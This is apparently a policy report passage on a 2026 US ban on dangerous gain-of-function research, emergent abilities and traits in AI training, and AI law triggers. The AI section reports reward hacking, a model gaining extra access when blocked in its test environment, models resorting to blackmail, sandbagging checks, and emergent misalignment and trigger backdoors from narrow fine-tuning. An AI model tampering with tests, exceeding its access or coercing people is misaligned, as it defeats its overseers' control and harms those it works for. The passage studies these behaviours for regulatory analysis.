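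The policy addresses benefits in a footnote to its definition of dangerous research. The footnote states that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". On one reading, a project with enough medical value falls outside the definition of "dangerous", which makes the ban a balancing test. On the other, the footnote only advises reviewers and the ban is nearly absolute, as the policy's opening suggests by ruling out such research "in any circumstance".

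The difference matters because experts disagree about the benefits. GAO interviewed eight specialists about gain-of-function research of concern. Seven thought it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Under the balancing reading, a reviewer could clear or reject the same project depending on which four specialists they believe.

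Unlike the 2017 framework, the policy doesn't exempt surveillance or vaccine development as categories, but it states that it "does not prohibit development of essential medical products". If officials treat that statement as an exemption, a project's stated aim could once again determine whether the ban applies to it.

### Halting within 24 hours

Federally funded scientists must evaluate their work continuously. If a project turns out to be potentially dangerous, they must halt it, analyse the risks and inform the agency. If it may meet the policy's stricter definition of dangerous, they must stop immediately and notify the agency and their institution within 24 hours.

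This is a stopping rule for all federally funded biology, and it repairs two faults in EcoHealth's. It sets an explicit deadline, and the word "may" means that a scientist has to report a doubtful result instead of arguing privately that it does not count. It also requires scientists to keep looking for such results. But the new policy does not specify how much extra growth or spread makes an agent more harmful, so scientists have to decide that unaided. EcoHealth's rule at least had a tenfold limit to argue about. The risk plan for each reviewed project would be a sensible place to record a numerical limit and the test used to measure it.

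An agency may punish violations by revoking current funding and barring a scientist or institution from federal life-science money for up to five years. Compliance also becomes material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. "Failure to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" is punishable too. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, this failure is negligence at most, and the rule doesn't require that a reasonable scientist would have recognised the danger. Agencies have discretion over penalties, and they would be wise to spare people who missed something nobody could have seen.

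The rule can also penalize scientists for being honest. Once a project has achieved a listed outcome that could do serious harm, it falls under the ban, so reporting a surprise may end the grant. If the grant has two years left, a scientist who reports the result loses two years of funding, while one who conceals it and is caught loses those two years plus five more. Concealment therefore has the lower expected loss of funding if the chance of being caught is below two in seven, or about 29%. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists deny that their work is dangerous, but an audit might not uncover a result that came after the statement.

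Most scientists aren't that calculating, and a false-claims suit would add to the penalties for lying. Still, an agency could encourage honest reporting at little cost by promising scientists who promptly report an unexpected result that it will help fund a safer version of the project.

### Private money and computer models

The ban applies to federal money. Universities that receive federal life-science funding must also look for dangerous research that others fund and report it to their main funding agency once a year, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. Boston University would have had to report its hybrid if the work met either definition. A company with no federal funding has no duties under the policy, though ignoring it may hurt the company's chances of getting a grant later.

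The White House acknowledges in a footnote that a complete ban would need new legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate that September, would create an independent board by law, but that board, too, would review federal funding. Other countries make their own rules, and Patnaik (2026) argues in *Beyond Fauci* that oversight of cross-border research remains national and fragmented.

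The policy largely excludes purely computational work. Scientists may use federal money to build biological software or design new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will instead monitor research that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

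There is a decent case for drawing the line there, since a design on a screen cannot infect anyone and most biological software has nothing to do with weapons. But the policy elsewhere treats information as a possible source of serious harm, and a good design is information. A laboratory that copies it may have no federal grant and so fall outside the policy, which makes controls on the supply of synthetic DNA more important. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* lists an NIH notice of November 13, 2026, that will require NIH grant recipients, from July 2027, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow national screening rules. That requirement doesn't bind private buyers either.

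### Mirror organisms

Another footnote bars the creation of mirror organisms. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, but none exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape immune systems, predators and many drugs, and so spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

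This case is hard for most of the triggers. A measured-result test is useless if the first successful result might be impossible to contain, and there is no past experience from which to estimate an accident rate. A ban therefore has to apply before anyone succeeds, and regulators have to decide how long before.

The path to mirror bacteria has at least three stages. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The next stage would be the molecular machinery for making such molecules in quantity, and the last would be a living cell. The 38 scientists recommended that funders judge research by its purpose, refusing to support work that aims to create mirror bacteria without restricting useful work on mirror molecules. This test works now because nobody could make such a cell by accident. It would work less well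 once researchers were close to making one, because a laboratory could complete most of the machinery for an innocent reason and leave only a short step for someone else.

The federal footnote covers "creation", which describes the last stage, but combined with "seeks" it would also cover an early project that openly aimed at a mirror cell. A project on the machinery alone would be covered only if it carried a substantial risk of producing an organism, which it currently would not. The policy concerns research that makes an existing agent more harmful, and a mirror cell would be something new, so the footnote is there to remove doubt about whether the policy applies.

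A ban should probably start at the stage where further work would remove much of the remaining difficulty but add little benefit that safer work could not provide. For mirror life, this would leave the molecules unrestricted and put some of the machinery under review. That stage would change as the science advances, so it needs regular review. The policy requires a review at least every four years, which may be too slow. Some scientists quoted by 虎嗅网 think that any ban is premature. Their argument would be stronger if a ban on the final stage prevented much useful research, but drug makers need only the molecules and can work without the cell.

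### Reactions to the ban

NIH welcomed the policy. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, described it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work.

The text supports only part of that second claim. Under the 2017 framework, the hardest cases went to a panel inside HHS, NIH's parent department, and the 2024 policy kept review at that level. The new body serves the whole government, so it does move those cases outside the department that wants to fund them. But the scientist makes the first judgement, the university certifies it and the funding agency checks it, so a project that all three consider harmless reaches the body only through an audit. The body also only advises,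 and the agency still makes the funding decision.

ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the old departmental reviews, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The standard is single, but it's hard to call it clear when the policy's text gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in one section and 120 days in another.

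Lipsitch, who wanted tighter rules, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the "error bars" on how agencies might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". This is a fair description of the text, because agencies could allow much of the research that worried him by reading the benefit footnote generously, or stop a great deal of ordinary microbiology by reading "substantial risk" strictly.

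Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease. The text doesn't support her claim about intent, since it explicitly protects medical products and provides a route for uncertain cases. Her worry about the policy's effect is better founded. Like critics of the 2014 pause, she points out that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will do. The second tier and the duty to halt are reasonable ways to deal with that problem, but it is unreasonable to impose a five-year ban for failing to recognise an unexpected result.

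The American Society for Microbiology, whose members would bear much of the burden, objected to the broad definitions, the high penalties and the ambiguous border between the two tiers, and predicted a "ban on swaths of research" (ASM, 2026). The society is right that the border is ambiguous, but whether the ban covers as much research as it fears depends on how agencies apply the condition about harm to society, which was supposed to become clearer in the autumn.

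The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent body and, in its implementation section, 120 days to publish guidance. Counted from July 20, those deadlines fell on October 18 and November 17, 2026. Harvard Medical School, whose list had entries up to November 16, showed no NIH guidance on the policy and advised institutions to keep watching for it. Neither the guidance nor the body's membership appears to have been published by early December. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency paused in 2025 stay paused until both are in place.

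## Capabilities and traits that AI training produced without aiming at them, 2022 to 2026

A virologist who alters a flu virus can usually name the properties the change might affect. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have less basis for such predictions. They choose the data, computing power and scoring rules, then test the finished model to find out what it can do. Some of the abilities and dispositions they find are emergent, meaning that the developers did not train for them.

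### Prediction, then reinforcement

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a developer runs a huge amount of text and computer code through the model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability.

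The penalty for each token is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The penalty is 1 if *p* is 1/2 and 3 if *p* is 1/8. The only aim of this stage is to reduce the average penalty, which is called the loss.

The formula for the training loss contains nothing about chemistry or breaking into computers. But people write down what they know, so a model that has picked up some of their knowledge predicts their writing better. For example, a model that can spot the faulty line in a program can better predict the rest of a bug report. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, including skills that someone could later use for another purpose.

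In the second stage, developers turn this predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training program makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is to repair software, the score might depend on whether the software passes its tests. Careful checking can raise that score, but so can tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

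A developer can truthfully declare that it is training a better coding assistant, but a regulator will learn little from this about what else the model will be able to do.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that overall performance has tended to improve smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Particular abilities are harder to forecast. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were missing from smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives examples that include unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. If abilities do arrive this way, tests on a small model give little warning of what a larger one will be able to do.

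In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University replied that most of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
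|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who scored only whole answers would see almost no improvement and then a sudden jump, even though scoring each digit would have shown steady improvement.

Hacking tests from 2026 show the same pattern. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It gives a model up to 16 points for its progress from triggering a crash to running any code an attacker likes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the earlier Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 points and Opus 5 averaged 10.1 when the testers encouraged them to keep trying. That average, which includes partial credit, less than doubled, but the number of complete attacks rose about fiftyfold, from 2 to 99, counting attempts with and without encouragement.

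Schaeffer's argument is more encouraging for forecasters, who can watch partial progress, than for regulators. The harm often depends on the all-or-nothing score, since an attacker who completes only three-quarters of the steps needed to break into a computer does not gain access.

Forecasts for a whole field have been more accurate than forecasts for single tasks, though they still get the timing wrong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking and security tests into one index. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), so someone extending the trend line would have expected this level of skill around November. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also called the model a step up in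 a field that was "already rapidly improving".

That forecast is respectable, but a developer who planned safeguards for November would have been badly late. It also benefits from hindsight, because models had nearly reached the top scores on many of the older tests, and researchers released some of the most informative tests, including ExploitBench, only after Mythos Preview appeared.

### The unexpected capabilities problem

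Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, based a policy argument on this uncertainty. They wrote that dangerous abilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release, and called this the "unexpected capabilities problem".

A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and its abilities can grow after training ends. Users discovered that some models solved more problems if told to reason step by step, and customers can add tools or train a model further on their own data. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a meaningless string of letters that made it malfunction. A model may therefore be able to do considerably more than a test at the end of training shows.

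"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) excludes narrow models, such as one built to design toxic compounds, from its proposal. The developer of such a model intends or at least foresees the danger, which the paper argues makes legal responsibility much easier to establish. For frontier models, the paper considers what a model "could" do, which is a foreseeable-outcome test with a low bar. It suggests the amount of computing power used in training as a first practical sign of danger and mentions 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure that the American rule on model weights later used.

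The authors conceded that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have abilities that seriously threatened public safety. They were asking governments to act on a forecast based on a general record of surprises. A critic could fairly have objected that nobody can refute the prediction that "the next model might be dangerous". That objection became much weaker over the next three years, as developers and researchers reported specific cases.

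### Insecure code and broader malice

Training can also change how a model behaves. In February 2025 researchers reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several follow-ups. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further on specialised examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply that contained only code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

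As expected, the model now wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model score the answers for harm. Twenty percent of the answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned. The model asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

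The team also trained comparison models to find out which feature of the examples was responsible.

| Extra training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code, given to users who had asked for ordinary help | 20% |
| Secure code for similar requests | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, given to users who had asked for it | No similar effect |
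| Compliance with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model obeyed such requests |

The fourth row matters most for research rules. In its examples, the user explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for instance for educational purposes. The code was the same, but the broader malicious behavior did not appear.

Betley and colleagues hypothesize that what the model learns depends on the intent it infers from the assistant's replies. A programmer who slips flawed code to an unsuspecting customer is doing harm, even though giving the same code to a teacher would be helpful. Training on thousands of harmful examples may strengthen a general pattern of harmful behaviour, which then appears in other conversations. Later research partly supports this. One group found that training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened an internal feature, which they called a "toxic persona",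 and that this feature then became active on questions unrelated to code.

The purpose shown in the training examples made the difference between the models. The researchers' own purpose was the same in every row of the table, so a regulator could not have used it to predict which model would turn out badly, and the results do not support purpose tests. A security firm with good aims could still get the same malicious behaviour if it trained a model to write flawed code for testing its own defences and the examples left out the reason.

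The motives that appear in a model's training text can change how the model turns out, whereas a virus has the same properties whether its maker wanted a vaccine or a weapon. Regulators would therefore have some reason to inspect the training text.

Testers could easily miss the problem, though. In another experiment, the team told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 15,000 of the resulting lists, in which numbers such as 666 often appeared. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training examples. The team also made models that misbehaved only when a message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

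It is less clear how often this would happen by accident. Most of the training sets that produce the effect are at least partly artificial, and another group found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure for the effect to appear. Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

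When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, because the model was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests. In one, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. The earlier Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight, and had a working exploit by morning.

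A month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody explicitly trained the new model for these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws.

Some outside observers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model directly on hacking. Exploits suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had hacking exercises from its safety tests and could have turned them into training tasks. Sharp gains in one skill also tend to follow practice at it.

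A third possibility is that training rewarded some hacking by mistake. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the company's reviewers did not catch every faulty training task in time. It also describes the model gaining extra access within its test environment when something blocked its way. If such attempts earned high scores, the model was practising ways around security even though nobody had set it that task.

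Anthropic's later models provide a partial test of these explanations. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on hacking and security tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. It then gave each model 250 attempts at a version of the Firefox exercise.

| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 |
| Opus 5 | 131 |
| Mythos 5, successor to Mythos Preview | 221 |

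If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, the sixfold rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came without any deliberate practice, which is good evidence that general improvement can produce a lot of hacking skill. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 fits better with the suspicion that Mythos had special practice in exploits. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 in 80%, but Opus 5 achieved only 4 complete takeovers, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Opus 5 also equalled or beat Mythos 5 on many tests unrelated to security. Special practice in exploits would produce this pattern, but so might greater strength at long and difficult tasks.

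British government testers saw a smaller difference. They judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as the Mythos models at attacking small, weakly defended company networks, according to results Anthropic reprinted in the system card. The early version completed one simulated attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts.

General improvement probably accounts for much of Mythos Preview's hacking skill, with an unknown contribution from deliberate or accidental practice. Developers seem to have some control over the result. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" hacking ability while training another model, Opus 4.7. But Opus 5 became much better at hacking even though its developer had decided not to train it for that, so a promise not to train for an ability is weak protection against a model acquiring it.

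### What a regulator could find out

A regulator with access to Mythos Preview could have confirmed that it wrote exploits, but could not have determined how it had learned to. Two models can reach the same score through different training, so the regulator would also need the list of training tasks and the records of which behaviour earned rewards. The best evidence would be a second training run without the tasks suspected of teaching the skill, which could cost as much as the first.

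The public cannot see those records. Anthropic removed passages from the published risk report to protect trade secrets and avoid helping people misuse its models. It gave its technical staff access to the full text and said some outside reviewers would receive it, so an inspector with legal powers could presumably obtain it too.

Even full access might not settle what the company was aiming at. If the model practised finding and repairing security flaws, one official could call this ordinary software engineering and another partial training in hacking. The Dutch judges in the bird flu case faced a similar choice among several linked aims, but there the scientist was at least describing an experiment he had designed step by step.

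Developers sometimes can't determine what in training produced a trait. Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source and found no definitive root cause. Its pre-release audits had not revealed how serious the problem was.

Under a purpose test, the legal status of Mythos Preview would have depended on this unresolved question about its training, while an official applying a measured-result test would only have had to count the exploits.

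### Traits that grow during training

Anthropic's risk update describes five ways a model could acquire an unwanted trait. Anthropic expects that reviewers could find signs of only two of them in the tasks and data used in the second training stage.

| Source | How the trait arises | Signs in second-stage tasks or data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training rewards the bad behaviour itself | Yes |
| Emergent | Training rewards a narrower or milder fault, which leads to different bad behaviour elsewhere | Yes |
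| Pretraining | The model learns the behaviour from its original text, and later training fails to remove it | No |
| Proxy | Examples that are harmless one by one teach a bad lesson together, because they are unbalanced | No |
| Deceptive | The model behaves well during training while its undetected reasoning points elsewhere | No |

Anthropic thinks the pretraining route explains why its models have sometimes resorted to blackmail. It considers that route and the proxy route less severe at present because it sees no reason to expect the resulting behaviour to be strategic or consistent across situations.

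An unintended trait can develop gradually alongside the skill a developer wants. Betley and colleagues tested versions of an open model from Alibaba after every ten steps of extra training on secure or insecure code. The two groups changed in similar ways for about 40 steps. After that, the models trained on insecure code became steadily more likely to choose misaligned answers, while those trained on secure code levelled off or became less likely to do so. The models were still improving at their coding task at that point, so stopping training early does not look like a simple way to keep the skill and avoid the trait.

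Reward hacking can persist even when a developer looks for it. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training tasks for loopholes and fixed many problems, but it still observed some reward hacking of a kind it had seen in earlier runs. Anthropic believes it reduced the direct effects but did not eliminate them.

Some traits would distort the tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, assesses the risk that a model will deliberately do poor work on safety research. Such a model could read the stated aim of the research, so its score would depend on how the tester described the task. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no deliberate underperformance.

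Rare behaviour is also hard to measure. When Anthropic's staff used Opus 5, the company's monitoring caught the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a tester who examined 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of seeing no cases, and would need to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A model that people use millions of times a day would produce hundreds of cases daily.

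Testing can also produce dangerous knowledge. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers used it to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Carlini and colleagues, it found thousands that appeared to be serious, and one flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details. As with the mousepox paper, someone had to decide how much to publish. Here, the discoveries came before any customer could use the model, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

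### Foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseen

A by-product is foreseen if the developer expected it before training, foreseeable if the developer did not expect it but informed people had good reason to, and unforeseen if specialists had no good reason to expect it. The main cases fall roughly into these three categories.

| By-product | Category when it appeared | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad malice after training on insecure code | Unforeseen | It surprised specialists, including the team that found it |
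| Mythos Preview's exploits | Foreseeable | Hacking skill was already rising fast, though this model was months ahead of the trend |
| Opus 5's exploits | Foreseen | Anthropic had avoided training for them and had tests and safeguards ready |
| Reward hacking by Mythos Preview during training | Foreseen | It had happened in earlier runs, and Anthropic checked the training tasks for it beforehand |
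| Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence | Foreseeable | Anthropic had reported milder forms in earlier models, though nothing this severe |

Only one of the five is clearly unforeseen, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate by forecast, but that result depends heavily on how precisely one describes the outcome. Many people expected AI to become good at hacking. That is much less specific than predicting that a particular model would go from two Firefox exploits to 181, which Anthropic gave no hint of in its statement a month earlier. The Boston University virus had raised a similar difficulty, because its risk depended on which parent strain a reviewer compared it with. A forecast for a training run has to specify an ability and a level, or it will cover every large model and won't help anyone choose among them.

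By-products that were once unforeseeable can also become foreseeable. Emergent misalignment was a surprise in February 2025, but by April 2026 it was on Anthropic's list of known risks. A developer who trains a model on covertly flawed code can no longer call that outcome unforeseeable. Each published case helps developers predict later ones, but if a company hides an unexpected result, its competitors may repeat it.

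Regulators have to rely on measurement to find by-products that nobody has foreseen, and measurement works only if someone runs the right test. Betley and colleagues found the malice in their coding model because they asked it about things other than code. For a few possible traits, such as consciousness, there is no agreed test.

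## What AI laws and company rules take as their trigger, 2023 to 2026

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, most commercial AI systems did one job, such as ranking job applicants. A regulator could learn a good deal about such a system by asking what its maker had built it to do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, European legislators had to deal with models that had no single job. They kept a purpose test for AI products and added a different trigger for general-purpose models.

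The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. President Donald Trump revoked the October 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025.

| Rule | Operative words | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | "intended to be used" for a listed task, such as recruitment | Purpose test with a list |
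| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Measured-result test with an input proxy |
| EU, tools that make fake sexual images | "intended purpose" or "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | Purpose test or foreseeable-outcome test |
| US executive order of 2023 | "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous skills; 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a stopgap | Measured-result and foreseeable-outcome tests with an input proxy |
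| California and New York | more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Input proxy |

### Products and models under the EU Act

Under the AI Act, the company that develops a product and puts it on the market, called the provider, sets the product's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot that drafts emails is not a high-risk system, but it becomes one if the company sells it for ranking job applicants, even if the model stays the same. The purpose test works fairly well here because a seller has to tell customers what a product is for. The provider of a high-risk system must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

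A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Like the top-ten criterion in China's draft export rules, this standard changes as competitors advance. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users.

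The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user might. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Which trigger applies therefore depends on whether something is a model or a system, and the boundary is unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found no consistent definitions. They propose that a model is its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system also includes other parts, such as an interface. But a dangerous ability may depend on both. For example, a model that can write an exploit does more damage when the system around it includes a tool for running one. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court held an app's developers responsible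 for obscene output because the parts they had added to someone else's model had led the model to produce it.

### The July 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay to the fact that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The regulation left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

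The amendments also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2. It covers providers that intend their systems to make such material. It also covers providers without that aim if their system's design or abilities make such material foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and they have not installed adequate safeguards.

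The word "reproducible" is a useful addition to a foreseeable-outcome test because an inspector who suspects that a system makes banned images can repeat the request and see what happens, without guessing what the provider should have expected. The rule for people who use a system depends only on purpose, so someone who gets a banned image by accident has not broken it.

The European Union states that the ban should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to make images. The ban restricts the sale and use of a system but not its training. This approach can work when the harm comes from what customers do with a product, but it would work poorly for a model that can break into other people's computers during training.

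Under another amendment, an AI component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent danger or if its failure would endanger health and safety. A carmaker therefore cannot escape the rules by calling a braking aid a convenience feature. But a provider's declaration still matters if another company turns its system into a high-risk one. The original provider normally has to help with the paperwork, unless it clearly specified that nobody should make that change.

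### Whether the EU Act covers a training run

One of the AI Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company that trains a model to sell it does not qualify, however much science the work involves.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The exemption depends on timing, so it also covers commercially motivated work. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

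Read alone, these provisions exempt a commercial training run until release, whatever the model can do. Other parts of the Act suggest that duties begin earlier. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Article 55 requires the developer to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. A recital, which is not binding but guides interpretation, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

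The most sensible reading is that a developer planning a release must start its risk assessment during training, because it could hardly assess the risks of development afterwards. But if a company trained a model, let only its own engineers use it for eight months and then deleted it, the Commission would find it hard to punish the company for a poor risk assessment, even if the model had been more dangerous than any on sale.

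The Commission's July 2025 guidelines narrow the gap in one respect. They treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run and including the developer's later work on it. This makes it easier to bring more reinforcement learning on a model already on sale under the Act than a new model trained from scratch, even though the new model is likely to be less predictable.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to define risk tiers by what their models can do, and to estimate when those models will reach the next tier. They also agree to run quicker tests at points set in advance, such as after a given amount of time or training compute, and a fuller assessment before release. This combination of forecasts and repeated tests suits training better than a single test at the end.

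Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company can use the code to show that it is meeting its duties, but the European Union notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has complied.

### The American laws

The 2023 executive order applied to training more directly. It required companies developing powerful general-purpose models, or showing an intent to develop them, to report planned and current training runs to the federal government and share the results of safety tests. President Joe Biden based this requirement on a defence production law. The order did not require a company to stop if the results were bad.

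California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a model, developers would have had to build in a way to shut it down, and before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a rule limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous.

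SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, also uses a compute threshold but relies on disclosure. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or has started a training run meant to use that many. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk and following it.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

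- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore covers companies according to the compute they use, and requires them to plan for foreseeable outcomes. This resembles the American chemical safety rule written after Bhopal. Developers still have to work out for themselves how likely a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material", much as NIH officials had to interpret "reasonably anticipated".

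SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. A large developer's plan must address the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of such risks. California's law is clearer than the EU's on this point. But the state cannot refuse permission for a training run, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer.

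New York's legislature passed a firmer bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law drops the ban and largely follows California's, including on internal use. It also replaces a threshold of $100 million spent on computing with one of $500 million in revenue. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

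A company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, because a well-funded start-up can train a very capable model before it sells anything. Legislators use revenue thresholds to spare small companies paperwork. This is reasonable for a duty to publish plans, but much less so for a duty to prevent a catastrophe.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But federal officials have still intervened when a particular model alarmed them. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models.

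### Why legislators count operations

A standard approximation makes training compute easy to estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

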